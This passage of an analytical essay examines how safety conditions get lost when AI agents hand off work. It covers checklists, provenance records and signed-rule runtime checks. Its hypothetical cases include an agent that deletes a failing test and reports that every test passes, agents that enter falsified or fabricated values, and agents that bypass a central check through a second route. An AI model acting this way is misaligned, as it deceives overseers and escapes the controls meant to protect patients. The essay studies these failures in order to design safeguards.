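Romanchuk and Bondar identify three options, each with a drawback. An organisation can slow its agents to the speed of its reviewers and lose much of the benefit of automation. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch or system rather than for each decision, and accept that this person won't have seen every item. Or it can let the system decide and accept liability for the results, though Romanchuk and Bondar think the law for this is largely undeveloped.

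Reid and colleagues propose a version of the first. They would cap each reviewer's workload, and pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the queue exceeds the cap. They would also send only the riskier items to people and let software handle low-risk, reversible actions. If one in ten of the 400 daily items needed a person, the 40 reviews would take ten hours, which is more than one reviewer's working day but manageable for two.

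However, sorting items by risk depends on the handoff records. The third agent's record in the pump pipeline looked ordinary, so software that sorted items by their contents could well have classed it as routine and never shown it to the pharmacist.

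## Interface specifications and handover checklists

A rule can require a handoff record without specifying what the record should contain. Engineers often define the contents in an interface specification, a document that fixes what one part of a system passes to another, in which format and units, and under which conditions it is valid. Hospitals often use a handover checklist, which sets out what the person handing over must say and what the person taking over must confirm. For the infusion pump, a specification would require the concentration as a number in milligrams per millilitre, and a checklist would require someone to state whether anybody had read the label on the bag.

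Developers can build a specification into the messages that agents exchange. In a typed message, each field accepts only a certain kind of entry, such as a number or one of a few permitted words, and the software rejects any message with a missing or malformed field. If the message had included a required field for unfinished checks, the third agent in the pump pipeline could not have left out the pharmacist without causing an error. This is an advantage over free text, but a message with valid entries in every field can still contain wrong information.

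### The Mars Climate Orbiter: the right format, the wrong unit

In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft sent to study the weather on Mars. It cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Lockheed Martin built the orbiter and monitored it in flight, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it.

Flywheels kept the orbiter pointing the right way. They gradually built up too much spin, and the orbiter fired small thrusters to get rid of it. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off course, so the navigators had to know how strong each push was. A program on the ground calculated this and wrote the result to a file for JPL.

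The specification for that file required newton-seconds, the metric unit for a push of a given force and duration. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the program had supplied pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons. Suppose a firing delivered 10 pound-force seconds (the 10 is invented):

actual push = 10 × 4.45 = 44.5 newton-seconds

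push in JPL's calculation = 10 newton-seconds

JPL's software therefore counted only 10 ÷ 44.5, or about 22 per cent, of each push. The errors were small, but they added up over the nine-month journey. The last planned course correction was meant to bring the orbiter within 226 km of Mars. It came within about 57 km, and engineers thought it could not survive below 80 km.

Unlike the Hyatt drawings, which left out the loads on the connection, this specification gave the correct unit. The developers and testers didn't use it properly, and JPL's navigators assumed that the data complied with it. NASA found no evidence of an end-to-end test, which would have run a known thruster firing through both organisations' software and checked the resulting course. The specification did make it possible to establish afterwards who had departed from the requirement. In NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009),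 a case study for its staff, JPL's Tom Gavin attributes the failure to the missing end-to-end check and adds that "It's unfair to rely on any one person."

For the first four months of the flight, the file also had so many format errors that the navigators couldn't use it, and they worked instead from the contractor's emails about when the thrusters fired. Engineers fixed the format by April 1999. Within a week, the navigators saw that the figures seemed to understate the effect of the thruster firings, but they did not find out why. A badly formatted file is hard to overlook because the next program can't use it, but a program will accept a number in the wrong unit, so someone has to check whether the number makes sense.

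That was difficult to judge from tracking data alone, because JPL could measure the orbiter's motion towards or away from Earth, but the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. The orbiter's own software provided a better comparison. It calculated the effect of each firing in metric units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators learned of this only long after launch. NASA thought that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

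The navigators also raised the discrepancy by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies. They consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancy four days after the loss, and the wrong unit was discovered two days later. Consulting them in April might well have saved the mission.

The file's specification could not have covered everything the navigators needed to know. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter over every day to cancel the effect of sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel, but they later dropped the plan and nobody told the navigators. The thrusters then had to fire 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, which multiplied the effect of the wrong unit. Even a correctly formatted list of every firing could have left out the reason there were so many.

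A second spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, was already on its way. NASA recommended checking all data exchanged between JPL and Lockheed Martin against the specifications, and comparing the lander's main navigation results with those from other methods. The comparison is the stronger safeguard because it could also reveal an error in a specification that everyone had followed.

### What doctors say at a change of shift

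Hospitals have tested handover checklists on real patients. I-PASS is a programme for junior doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. Its name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, also called read-back, the doctor taking over repeats the main points so the departing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

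Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied I-PASS in the children's wards of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They measured errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, then measured errors again in the same six months a year later. The hospitals started at different times, which made it less likely that an outside event explained the results.

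Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. The spoken handover took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after, so the improvement didn't require longer conversations.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, and the nurses who looked for errors knew whether it had started. Two doctors who did not know this classified each incident, but they agreed only about 70 per cent of the time before discussing their differences. The figure for unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which supports Starmer and colleagues' view that the programme caused the improvement, because healthier patients or laxer record-keeping would probably have lowered that figure too.

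It is harder to tell which part of the programme worked, because the doctors also attended a two-hour workshop, practised handovers in role play and received feedback from senior doctors who watched them. Written and spoken handovers became more complete at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, which would include the pump overdose, hardly changed, going from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions. Better handovers may do less to prevent errors that begin when someone writes or fills a prescription.

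### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in 101

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Among other things, team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, and count the sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison for nearly every hospital in the province that performed surgery.

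| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations at 101 hospitals |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not significant) |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not significant) |

Several explanations for the difference are plausible, and more than one may be right.

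Ontario's hospitals may have marked the checklist complete without properly doing the checks. The province made them publish how often they used it, and from mid-2010 the overall reported rate never fell below 98 per cent. Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher, doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, staff completed the whole checklist in only 39 per cent of operations, and deaths fell only among those patients. But that comparison probably makes incomplete checklists look worse than they are, since staff may skip items when a patient is in serious danger.

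Ontario also didn't require surgical teams to train together. That may matter, because most other studies that found a large benefit combined the checklist with extensive training or a broader safety programme. But it can't be the full explanation, because 97 of the 101 hospitals reported running an educational or other special programme.

Alternatively, the early study may have overestimated the benefit. People often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not explain the fall in complications, but the staff still knew their hospital was taking part. Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish their results.

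The checklist may help most where basic precautions are missing. In the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 per cent, partly because three hospitals began giving them in the operating room instead of on the ward. The death rate fell significantly only at the hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. At those in richer countries it fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. Ontario's patients also faced less risk to begin with, since about 60 per cent went home the same day, compared with about 10 per cent in the early study.

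Ontario's results are statistically compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. The checklist may therefore have had a modest benefit, but it is very unlikely to halve deaths in hospitals like these.

Later randomized trials didn't settle the matter. A 2016 review, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, describes two. In a trial of 700 patients in India, deaths fell but the total rate of complications did not, and the surgical teams knew which patients were in which group. In a trial of 4,475 patients in Norway, complications fell, but the researchers left out the quarter of operations in which staff were supposed to use the checklist but didn't. If staff tended to skip the checklist in difficult cases, leaving out those operations made it look more effective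 than it would be in ordinary use.

A pipeline of AI agents could reach 100 per cent compliance on its first day, because the software can refuse to pass on an incomplete form. That figure would reveal about as much as Ontario's did. (No one in these medical studies was writing about AI agents, so the comparison is an inference.)

### An early test of structured handoffs between agents

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested whether a more formal handoff improves agents' answers. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on it, and a critic reviewed the result. In the simple version, each agent passed on the question and its current answer. In the structured version, the software checked each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format.

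Barrak compared the two versions in eight combinations of three models, on three sets of questions: PythonIO (programming), LogiQA (logic) and AGIEval (mostly school and university entrance exams). Structured handoffs improved accuracy in 17 of the 24 comparisons, made no difference in two and reduced it in five. The largest gain was 36 percentage points, on PythonIO, and the largest loss was 2.3 points, on AGIEval. Results on LogiQA ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.8.

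The 36-point gain is weaker evidence for structured handoffs than it seems. Barrak also reports each model's error rate as planner, before any handoff. The last column below is calculated from those rates, which combine all the structured pipelines that began with the same model.

| Questions | Planner, executor, critic | Simple | Structured | Planner's answer in structured runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
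| PythonIO | Claude, Claude, Claude | 61.4% | 97.6% | 96.1% |
| PythonIO | Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 71.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| AGIEval | GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 57.4% | 77.2% | 59.5% |
| AGIEval | Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 89.0% | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| LogiQA | Claude, Claude, Claude | 79.6% | 79.5% | 78.0% |

In the all-Claude pipeline on PythonIO, the planner was right about 96 per cent of the time, so the handoffs can have added very little. The same model scored 54 per cent when it answered alone. Its instructions or the way it had to answer must also have changed, and that change probably accounts for most of the 36 points.

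The pipeline that began with Gemini is better evidence. Gemini alone got 99 per cent of the PythonIO questions right, but the simple pipeline scored 72 per cent, close to GPT-4o's 69 per cent alone. GPT-4o, the last agent, seems to have often answered the question afresh and discarded a correct answer. With structured handoffs, the pipeline kept the correct answers. But GPT-4o also did better as a planner than it had alone, so different instructions may explain part of this gain too.

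In the all-GPT-4o pipeline on AGIEval, accuracy rose from about 60 per cent at the planning stage to 77 per cent at the end. The later agents evidently corrected many of the planner's mistakes.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Barrak calls one of the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the set-up and Claude Sonnet 4 in the results, so it isn't clear which one produced the results. One gain on LogiQA is given as 3.8 points in the results table and 7.0 in the text. All the models are well behind those available in late 2026. Structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and took far longer to answer.

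More importantly for safety, the agents only answered multiple-choice questions. Their answers included no condition that someone must meet before acting on them, so the experiment can't show whether a structured handoff would preserve the pharmacist's check.

In 2026, a structured format prevented forbidden actions in Sun and colleagues' test of repeated compression, but in *Signed but Not Safe*, published the same year, one only slightly reduced a small model's violations. Such a format seems to help an agent that can do the task but might leave something out, and to help much less if the agent couldn't have done the task anyway.

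### A checklist for the infusion pump

A short form could accompany the settings through the pump pipeline. The entries below are what the first agent would write if it had assumed that the bag holds 1 mg/mL. Four of the lines are the parts of a blocker that ended forbidden actions when it was restored in Sun and colleagues' repair tests.

| Line on the form | First agent's entry | What software can verify | What it can't verify from the form |
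|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 2 mg/h | The number and unit match the doctor's order | Whether the doctor ordered the right dose |
| Concentration | 1 mg/mL | The entry is a number in mg/mL | What the bag holds |
| Basis for the concentration | Assumed | The entry is "assumed", "read from label" or "not known" | Whether anyone read the label |
| Stop status | Blocked | The pump stays off while the entry is "blocked" | Whether an agent was right to change the entry |
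| Unmet condition | Pharmacist must read the label on the bag | The line isn't empty | Whether anything else needs checking |
| Owner | Pharmacist on duty, notified at 14:05 | The pharmacist is on today's rota and the message arrived | Whether the pharmacist has understood it |
| Fallback | Leave the pump off; call the doctor at 14:20 | The line isn't empty | Whether the patient can wait that long |
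| Read-back | To be completed by the next agent | The next agent's version matches the lines above | Whether the next agent will act on it |

The form would have prevented the original failure, because no agent could have omitted the condition. It would not stop an agent from entering something false. If the second agent changes "assumed" to "read from label" and "blocked" to "ready", the software accepts both entries because they are permitted, then checks the rate and finds the arithmetic correct. The bag holds 2 mg/mL, so the patient still gets a double dose, and the completed form falsely records that someone read the label.

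Required fields can encourage false entries. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers and misstated confidence among the common failings of language models. An agent that has to supply a number to finish its step may well make up a plausible one, which is how the 1 mg/mL got into the order. The form should accept "not known" as a valid entry, and the pump should stay off until someone replaces that entry with a value.

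Reid and colleagues also point out that agents do best in software engineering, where a program can test the result and errors soon show up, and worse in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can judge the work. The pump involves both kinds of check. A program can test the division, but it can't establish the concentration by comparing fields, because that depends on which bag is on the ward.

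The hospital could deal with this by controlling who fills in each line. If only the pharmacist's login or a scanner on the ward could enter "read from label", an agent could not enter it by mistake. The pharmacist could still enter it without looking, and the pharmacy could have put the wrong label on the bag. But the hospital would then depend on a person doing a specific task rather than on an agent's description of it.

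### Reading it back

Unlike a required field, read-back sends information back to the party that supplied it. In the pump pipeline, the second agent might return "Rate 2 mL/h at 1 mg/mL, pharmacist to confirm". The first agent, or a program with its original entries, could detect that "do not start" was missing and hold the work until the second agent restored the instruction.

This could also have helped the Mars Climate Orbiter. If JPL's navigators had read a figure back as "10 newton-seconds", with the unit spoken aloud, an engineer who knew that the thruster data were in pounds would have had a good chance of noticing. (NASA does not discuss this possibility.)

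Read-back is weaker evidence of understanding for agents than for doctors. A doctor who repeats a plan in different words has probably understood it, but a language model can copy or rephrase a warning and then fail to follow it. Barrak's agents never had to read anything back, so that experiment is not evidence either way. A stricter read-back would ask the receiving agent what it is forbidden to do and what would change that, then compare its answers with the form. Even this only tests whether the message arrived intact, so if the first agent had recorded 1 mg/mL as a fact, a perfect read-back would confirm the mistake.

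The wording of the question matters for people too. If the approval screen leaves the concentration blank and asks for the figure printed on the bag, the pharmacist has to read the label. The software can then compare figures from two independent sources, the pharmacist's 2 and the agent's 1, and keep the pump off because they differ. JPL's navigators also had two independent figures to compare, but for months they didn't know it.

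## Records of where an assumption came from and who changed it

On the hospital's form, an agent could replace "assumed" with "read from label", and anyone who opened the form later would see only the new entry. A provenance record also keeps the old entry and shows where the information came from, who changed it and on what authority. In the pump pipeline, it could show that 1 mg/mL began as the first agent's guess, even if no later message mentioned this.

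### Tracing a figure back to its source

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general format for such records called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic elements. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a file, a figure or a car. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which can be a person, an organisation or software, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. Links between these elements show, for example, that an activity "used" one entity and generated another, which "was derived from" the first.

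W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of Betty, a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the links from the article to the chart, and from the chart to the step that grouped a government dataset by region. The record shows that Derek did that step for a firm called Chart Generators Inc., so Betty now knows which data to compare and whom to ask.

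The settings in the original pump example would have this chain behind them:

| Entity | Activity that produced it | Derived from | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, 2 mg/h | Writing the order | The doctor's assessment | Doctor |
| Concentration, 1 mg/mL | Reading the order | Nothing | First AI agent |
| Rate, 2 mL/h | Calculating | Dose and concentration | Second AI agent |
| Pump settings | Preparing settings | Rate and concentration | Third AI agent |

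The word "Nothing" in the second row would be enough to prevent the overdose. Before the pump starts, software could trace each setting back to its sources and require every branch to end at a doctor's order or a label that someone has read. The branch for the concentration ends at neither, so the pump would stay off. This would work even though the second agent dropped the word "assumed" and the third dropped the pharmacist.

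But the software has to record the links correctly. The first agent had read the doctor's order when it made up the concentration, so a program that linked every result to everything the agent had read would show the concentration as derived from the order. W3C warns against this inference with the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. PROV does not specify how to decide when one thing derives from another, so each system's designers have to. PROV-AGENT, published in 2025, extends the format to AI agents' prompts, replies and tool calls.

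### A new bag

Suppose instead that a pharmacist reads the label, the bag holds 1 mg/mL as labeled, and the pump correctly starts at 2 mL/h. Hours later, a nurse replaces the empty bag with one that holds 2 mg/mL. The rate should now drop to 1 mL/h to keep the dose at 2 mg an hour. If nobody changes it, the patient gets 4 mg an hour, even though a pharmacist checked the first bag as required.

The chain for the first bag runs like this:

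label on first bag → concentration, 1 mg/mL → rate, 2 mL/h → pump settings → pharmacist's approval

W3C uses "invalidation" for the end of an entity, such as when a special offer expires or a traffic light turns from green to red. Replacing the bag invalidates the first concentration. Software could then follow the chain forward and mark the rate, the settings and the approval for rechecking. The doctor's order doesn't depend on the bag, so it would remain valid.

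W3C's definition of invalidation covers only the entity itself, so the hospital would have to add a rule that spreads the mark to later results. It would also need the pump to pause or sound an alarm, because marking a record doesn't change what is flowing into the patient. A similar link from Boeing's safety assessment to the old 0.6-degree limit on MCAS would have marked the assessment as outdated on the day of the redesign. (Both applications are inferences from the standard.)

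A person or a scanner also has to record that the bag has changed. If a link is missing, an outdated figure stays unmarked, but if the software records too many links, it could mark half of the patient's file after one bag change, and staff would soon learn to dismiss the marks.

### The golden thread

England has required a record of this kind, called the golden thread, for new high-rise housing since October 2023. *Implementing the golden thread for higher-risk buildings under the Building Safety Act* (Lockhart and Hayes, 2026) defines it as all the information needed to show that a building complies with regulations and to manage its safety risks. The government commissioned a review from Judith Hackitt, an engineer, after a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Government response to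 residents voice, golden thread information* (2023) traces the new safety rules for occupied high-rise buildings to that review.

During design and construction, the client, for whom the work is done, has the duty. Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, the client must keep the information electronic, accurate, up to date and secure, and give it to the main designer or contractor on request. Before construction begins, the file must include the approved plans, the fire statement and the evidence that the design complies with building regulations. Anyone who changes the information must follow a procedure that records their name and the date, and the client must keep the earlier versions.

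The regulations also require the client to file a record of each proposed "controlled change" to the design, and to add a note if the builders never carry it out. At the Hyatt, nobody could later establish what Havens and G.C.E. had agreed on the telephone. If the rule had covered that change, a dated entry in a shared file would have settled the question. It might also have reminded someone that the written request was still missing.

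Once people live in the building, "accountable persons" take over the duty. If a building has several, *Keeping information about higher-risk buildings*, from a later set of regulations, makes each responsible for the information about their own part. An accountable person who leaves without passing the record to their successor can face a fine and up to two years in prison, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide, *Building Safety Act the golden thread of information*. Few other rules attach a criminal penalty to a handoff. Wales has a similar duty to keep digital records, which the Welsh Government (2026) explained in guidance in June.

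It's too early to know whether the golden thread makes buildings safer. The main test of the construction record is "gateway 3", when the Building Safety Regulator checks the finished work before people may move in. No new building that started under the full regime had reached this stage by November 2026, and the regulator expects the first application in April 2027, according to Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly*.

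Most applications so far have been for refurbishments. By 28 June 2026, the regulator had decided 124 of these and approved 86 per cent, taking a median of 16 weeks (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data April to June 2026*, 2026). In the 12 weeks to 1 November, it approved 31 applications of all kinds and returned 11 as invalid for faults such as missing safety documents (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data*, 2026). The median approval took 21 weeks, against a legal deadline of eight.

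About a quarter of the applicants in that period reached the final check with an incomplete file. This suggests that the check catches missing records and that many firms still struggle to keep records.

Leanne Beirne, an architect, told Inside Housing that Gateway 3 is "not a time for review of the design", because the regulator has already approved the design at an earlier stage. A complete golden thread would show that the builders followed the approved plans, but in Miami the builders mostly did so and the error was in the plans themselves.

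### Rules that stop governing what agents do

PROV and the golden thread record what happened. In May 2026 Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, proposed a record that could also stop an action. They call the underlying problem constraint drift, which they define as the loss of a safety rule's "operational force" during a run. In their account, a rule has operational force if:

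- it is available when an agent is about to act;
- it is attached to the permission under which the agent acts;
- software can check it against what the action would do;
- someone can later reconstruct why the action was allowed.

The pharmacist's check in the pump example failed all four conditions by the time the fourth agent started the pump, even though the first agent's note still contained the rule.

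Li and colleagues describe drift in five places: memory, delegated authority, the flow of private information, the evidence kept for later, and training or optimisation that rewards finished tasks. In their example of drift in memory, "do not delete outside auth" (the folder with the login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files". An agent could then delete a failing test during cleanup and report that every test passes. The five can overlap, and they don't claim the list is complete.

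Their remedy is to keep each important rule outside the agents' messages, as a signed token. A central system that the agents do not control issues and digitally signs each token. The signature shows who issued the token and whether it has been altered. The pump entries below are invented.

| Part of the token | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | Rule 12, version 1 |
| Hash of the rule's wording | A fingerprint of "Do not start until a pharmacist confirms the concentration" |
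| Test that software can run | A pharmacist has entered the concentration of the bag now on the pump |
| Scope | Starting this pump or changing its rate |
| Priority | Above any instruction to start on time |
| Expiry | The end of this patient's treatment |

A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing even one letter of the rule changes the hash, so the hash ties the test to the exact wording that people agreed on.

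### Checks before an action and a log after it

Before an agent takes a critical action, such as deleting a file or starting the pump, the central system makes six checks:

1. The agent is working from the latest set of rules and permissions.
2. The agent holds a valid permission that nobody has withdrawn.
3. The action's effects fall within that permission.
4. The action doesn't send private information somewhere it may not go.
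5. Every rule in force passes its test.
6. The agent has supplied the required evidence.

If any check fails, the system blocks the action. In the pump pipeline, the fourth agent's request would fail the fifth check because no pharmacist had entered a concentration. The check would work even though the third agent's message contained only two numbers. A new bag would require a new entry, since the pharmacist's earlier one would refer to the old bag.

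The system logs its decision whether or not it allows the action. Each entry includes the agent, the time, the decision and the reason, plus hashes of the action, the permission and the evidence. The system then combines the entry with a running code for the whole log, called the root:

new root = hash(old root joined to hash(new entry))

Suppose someone changes the 50th entry in a log of 200. The entry's hash changes, which changes the 50th root and every root after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the final root can detect the change, but may not be able to tell what the original entry contained.

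The scheme could slow agents that work in parallel. The signed code that confirms an agent has the latest rules also depends on the log's root, which changes with every entry. Read literally, the scheme requires all the other agents to fetch a new code before their next critical action whenever one agent acts. Li and colleagues want to limit strong checks to critical actions for speed, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

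### Replaying 4,979 runs

Li and colleagues tested part of the scheme on AgentLeak, a collection of 4,979 recorded runs by teams of agents in healthcare, finance, law and business. The runs show how private information leaks through final answers, messages between agents and shared memory. A simplified version of the scheme removed information that the rules prohibited in each channel and logged its decisions. Li and colleagues compared this with no protection and with a filter on the final answer alone.

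| | No protection | Filter on final answers | Check on all three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a leak in the final answer | 27.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Runs with a leak in messages between agents | 68.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| Runs with a leak in shared memory | 46.7% | 46.7% | 2.7% |
| Runs with a leak anywhere | 68.9% | 68.8% | 5.7% |
| Log entries | 0 | 1,556 | 19,916 |

With only a filter on final answers, a user would see far fewer leaks, but almost as many runs would still contain a leak. The full check reduced leaks everywhere and wrote exactly four log entries per run, nearly 13 times as many as the filter.

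In a second analysis, Li and colleagues used separate test recordings to compare several policies for deciding what to remove. The strictest policy eliminated forbidden disclosures but made the final answers useless by also removing every permitted field. Policies that distinguished between permitted and forbidden fields kept all the permitted ones and had a forbidden disclosure rate of 1.7 per cent.

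These results provide little evidence about lost safety conditions. The check removed text from old recordings, so it can't show whether the agents would have finished their tasks without that text or found another way to pass it on. The test also didn't cover delegated permissions. Making an agent wait for a pharmacist is a different problem from hiding a patient's name, and it may be harder because the wait also delays the work.

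### What the guarantee assumes

Li and colleagues give a short proof that, under four ideal conditions, no critical action can happen unless it satisfies the current rules and permissions, and nobody can alter the log undetected once its root is public. Two of the conditions are that nobody can forge a signature and that nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash. Modern cryptography meets both well. The other two depend on how people build the system and are much harder to meet.

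Every critical action has to pass through the check. A nurse who starts the pump with the button on its front panel bypasses the check, and so does an agent with a second, forgotten route to the pump's controls. Such bypasses are a realistic worry, because the Florida bridge crew began tightening the rods before anyone had done the review the inspectors had asked for.

The software's test also has to capture what the rule means, and the system has to predict correctly what the action will do. If the hospital encoded the pharmacist's rule as "the concentration is not blank", the first agent's guess would pass. The action would still provably satisfy the encoded rule, but the patient would get a double dose.

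Li and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. They accept that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" may never become a clear test, and would leave such cases to written policy or human review. When the system is unsure what an action will do, they want it to refuse, isolate the action or ask a person. They also accept that rules can conflict. In the hospital, a patient may need the drug urgently while the only pharmacist is busy. Someone would have to decide in advance which rule wins to set the token's priority field, and the field wouldn't make that decision easier.

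### Proof that an agent had permission

The permission in the second check is a signed delegation credential. In Li and colleagues' design, it lists the agent, the task, the actions and channels allowed, any budget, the expiry date and the authority that granted it. In their example, a user wants agents to fix a login bug. One agent may edit only the login code, another may run tests, and a third may delete only temporary files, so the system blocks the third agent if it tries to delete a failing test.

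A credential shows that someone authorised an agent, but not that the agent is competent or truthful. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Yuan Sun, 2026) describes work by Prakash showing that a system that picks agents by their self-reported quality fails badly when nobody can verify those reports. An agent with a valid credential for filling in the concentration could still fill in a guess.

A chain of credentials also doesn't establish who is to blame. In a W3C example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. PROV records that all four are responsible in some way but, by design, does not specify how responsible each one is.

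Yuan Sun proposes a formula that would divide the responsibility. Each handoff gets a "delegation degree", from 0 if the receiving agent can only make recommendations to 1 if it acts without review. Suppose a hospital's main system delegates to a planning agent with a degree of 0.8, and the planner delegates to a calculating agent with a degree of 0.5:

planner's share = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

calculator's share = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

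Yuan Sun states that the shares always add up to one, but these add up to 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the authority that the main system kept, and the formula doesn't assign it to anyone. Giving the main system a share would easily fix the mistake.

In the original pump pipeline, all four agents acted without review, so every degree is 1. The fourth agent's share is then 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and everyone else's is zero. All the responsibility would fall on that agent, which received two numbers and no warning, and none on the agents that removed the warning or the hospital that built the pipeline. The formula measures who held the final decision, which is a poor guide to fault when that decision depended on what someone else had left out. Yuan Sun has published only the theory so far and plans experiments.

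### An engineering design with a hash at every stage

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows what a detailed record can do in real engineering. The team used a language model and conventional engineering software to design a floating foundation for a very large offshore wind turbine. The design needed 8.1 per cent less steel per megawatt than one that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. In August the team reported that the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, had approved the design in principle. That approval covers the concept and does not replace detailed design or inspection during construction.

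The system stores a hash of the files from every stage, along with its logs and the inputs to each calculation. The society's experts asked for clarification in three rounds, about the basic design, its strength and its moorings. Yu and colleagues could trace each question to the computation behind the disputed result. They report that this let them answer substantially faster, but they give no figure and had no case without the record for comparison.

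The record matters because the system changes its own settings as it works. For example, if a calculation fails to settle on an answer, the system may loosen the required precision and try again. That change could be reasonable or could hide a problem, and a reviewer couldn't tell which from the final result alone. The record lets the reviewer find the change and judge it.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the system accounts for manufacturing limits only through approximate instructions to the language model. The record and its hash would preserve those approximations but wouldn't show what the design left out. The model's choices can also vary between runs, so an auditor who repeats the work may get a different design. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend several runs with fixed software settings before anyone submits a design to a regulator.

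They also want the human engineer who submits the design to remain accountable for it, and the AI system to be treated as a collaborator, not a legal author. This is their own view, not a rule of the society. The engineer would be in a similar position to Gillum at the Hyatt, who had to answer for drawings that other people had prepared. With this record, the engineer could look up any step, which Gillum could not easily have done. But someone responsible for dozens of such designs would still lack the time to do so.

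### False entries, unread logs and private data

People and agents can make false entries in provenance records, just as they can in certificates and forms. If an agent writes "read from label" when nobody has read the label, a chained log will protect that false entry from alteration. A golden thread would have recorded G.C.E.'s report that the walkways were satisfactory, along with the firm's name and the date. An investigator would at least have known whom to ask, but the record probably wouldn't have deterred the firm, which put its name to the report anyway. It would help more to accept an entry like "read from label" only from a scanner on the ward, as the hospital's form could.

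Logs may also go unread. The Mars Climate Orbiter sent correct thruster figures to Earth for months before its navigators learned that they existed. No published study seems to have measured how often people read the logs of AI agents, but the number of entries is discouraging. If a hospital set up 500 pumps a day and each run produced four entries, as in the AgentLeak replay, staff would have 2,000 entries a day to read.

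The work on failure attribution suggests that software can do much of that reading with little effort, but those studies began with runs that people knew had failed. If the agents lost the pharmacist's check and the patient came to no harm, nobody would have a reason to search the log. An automatic check of the record before the pump starts doesn't require anyone to suspect a problem, which is a good reason to use the record then as well as after an accident.

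Very little is known about how much time or money these records take. Li and colleagues counted log entries but didn't measure what the checks required. In England, the long waits at gateway 3 are expensive for building owners, but the regulator's figures don't separate delay caused by keeping the golden thread from delay caused by staff shortages, poor applications and other problems.

Privacy conflicts more directly with keeping these records, because a log of everything each agent read would contain patients' names, diagnoses and drugs, and would be another place they could leak from. Li and colleagues recognise that keeping evidence for an audit conflicts with minimising personal data. Their log stores hashes instead of the content, but this helps only a little with short entries. Only a few concentrations are common for any one drug, so someone could hash each of them and see which hash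 matched.

An investigator can't read a hash either, so the hospital would have to keep the original records somewhere safer, such as the patient's own file. If it deleted those records to protect the patient's privacy, investigators could still verify that nobody had tampered with the log, but they couldn't use it to tell whether anyone had read the label.
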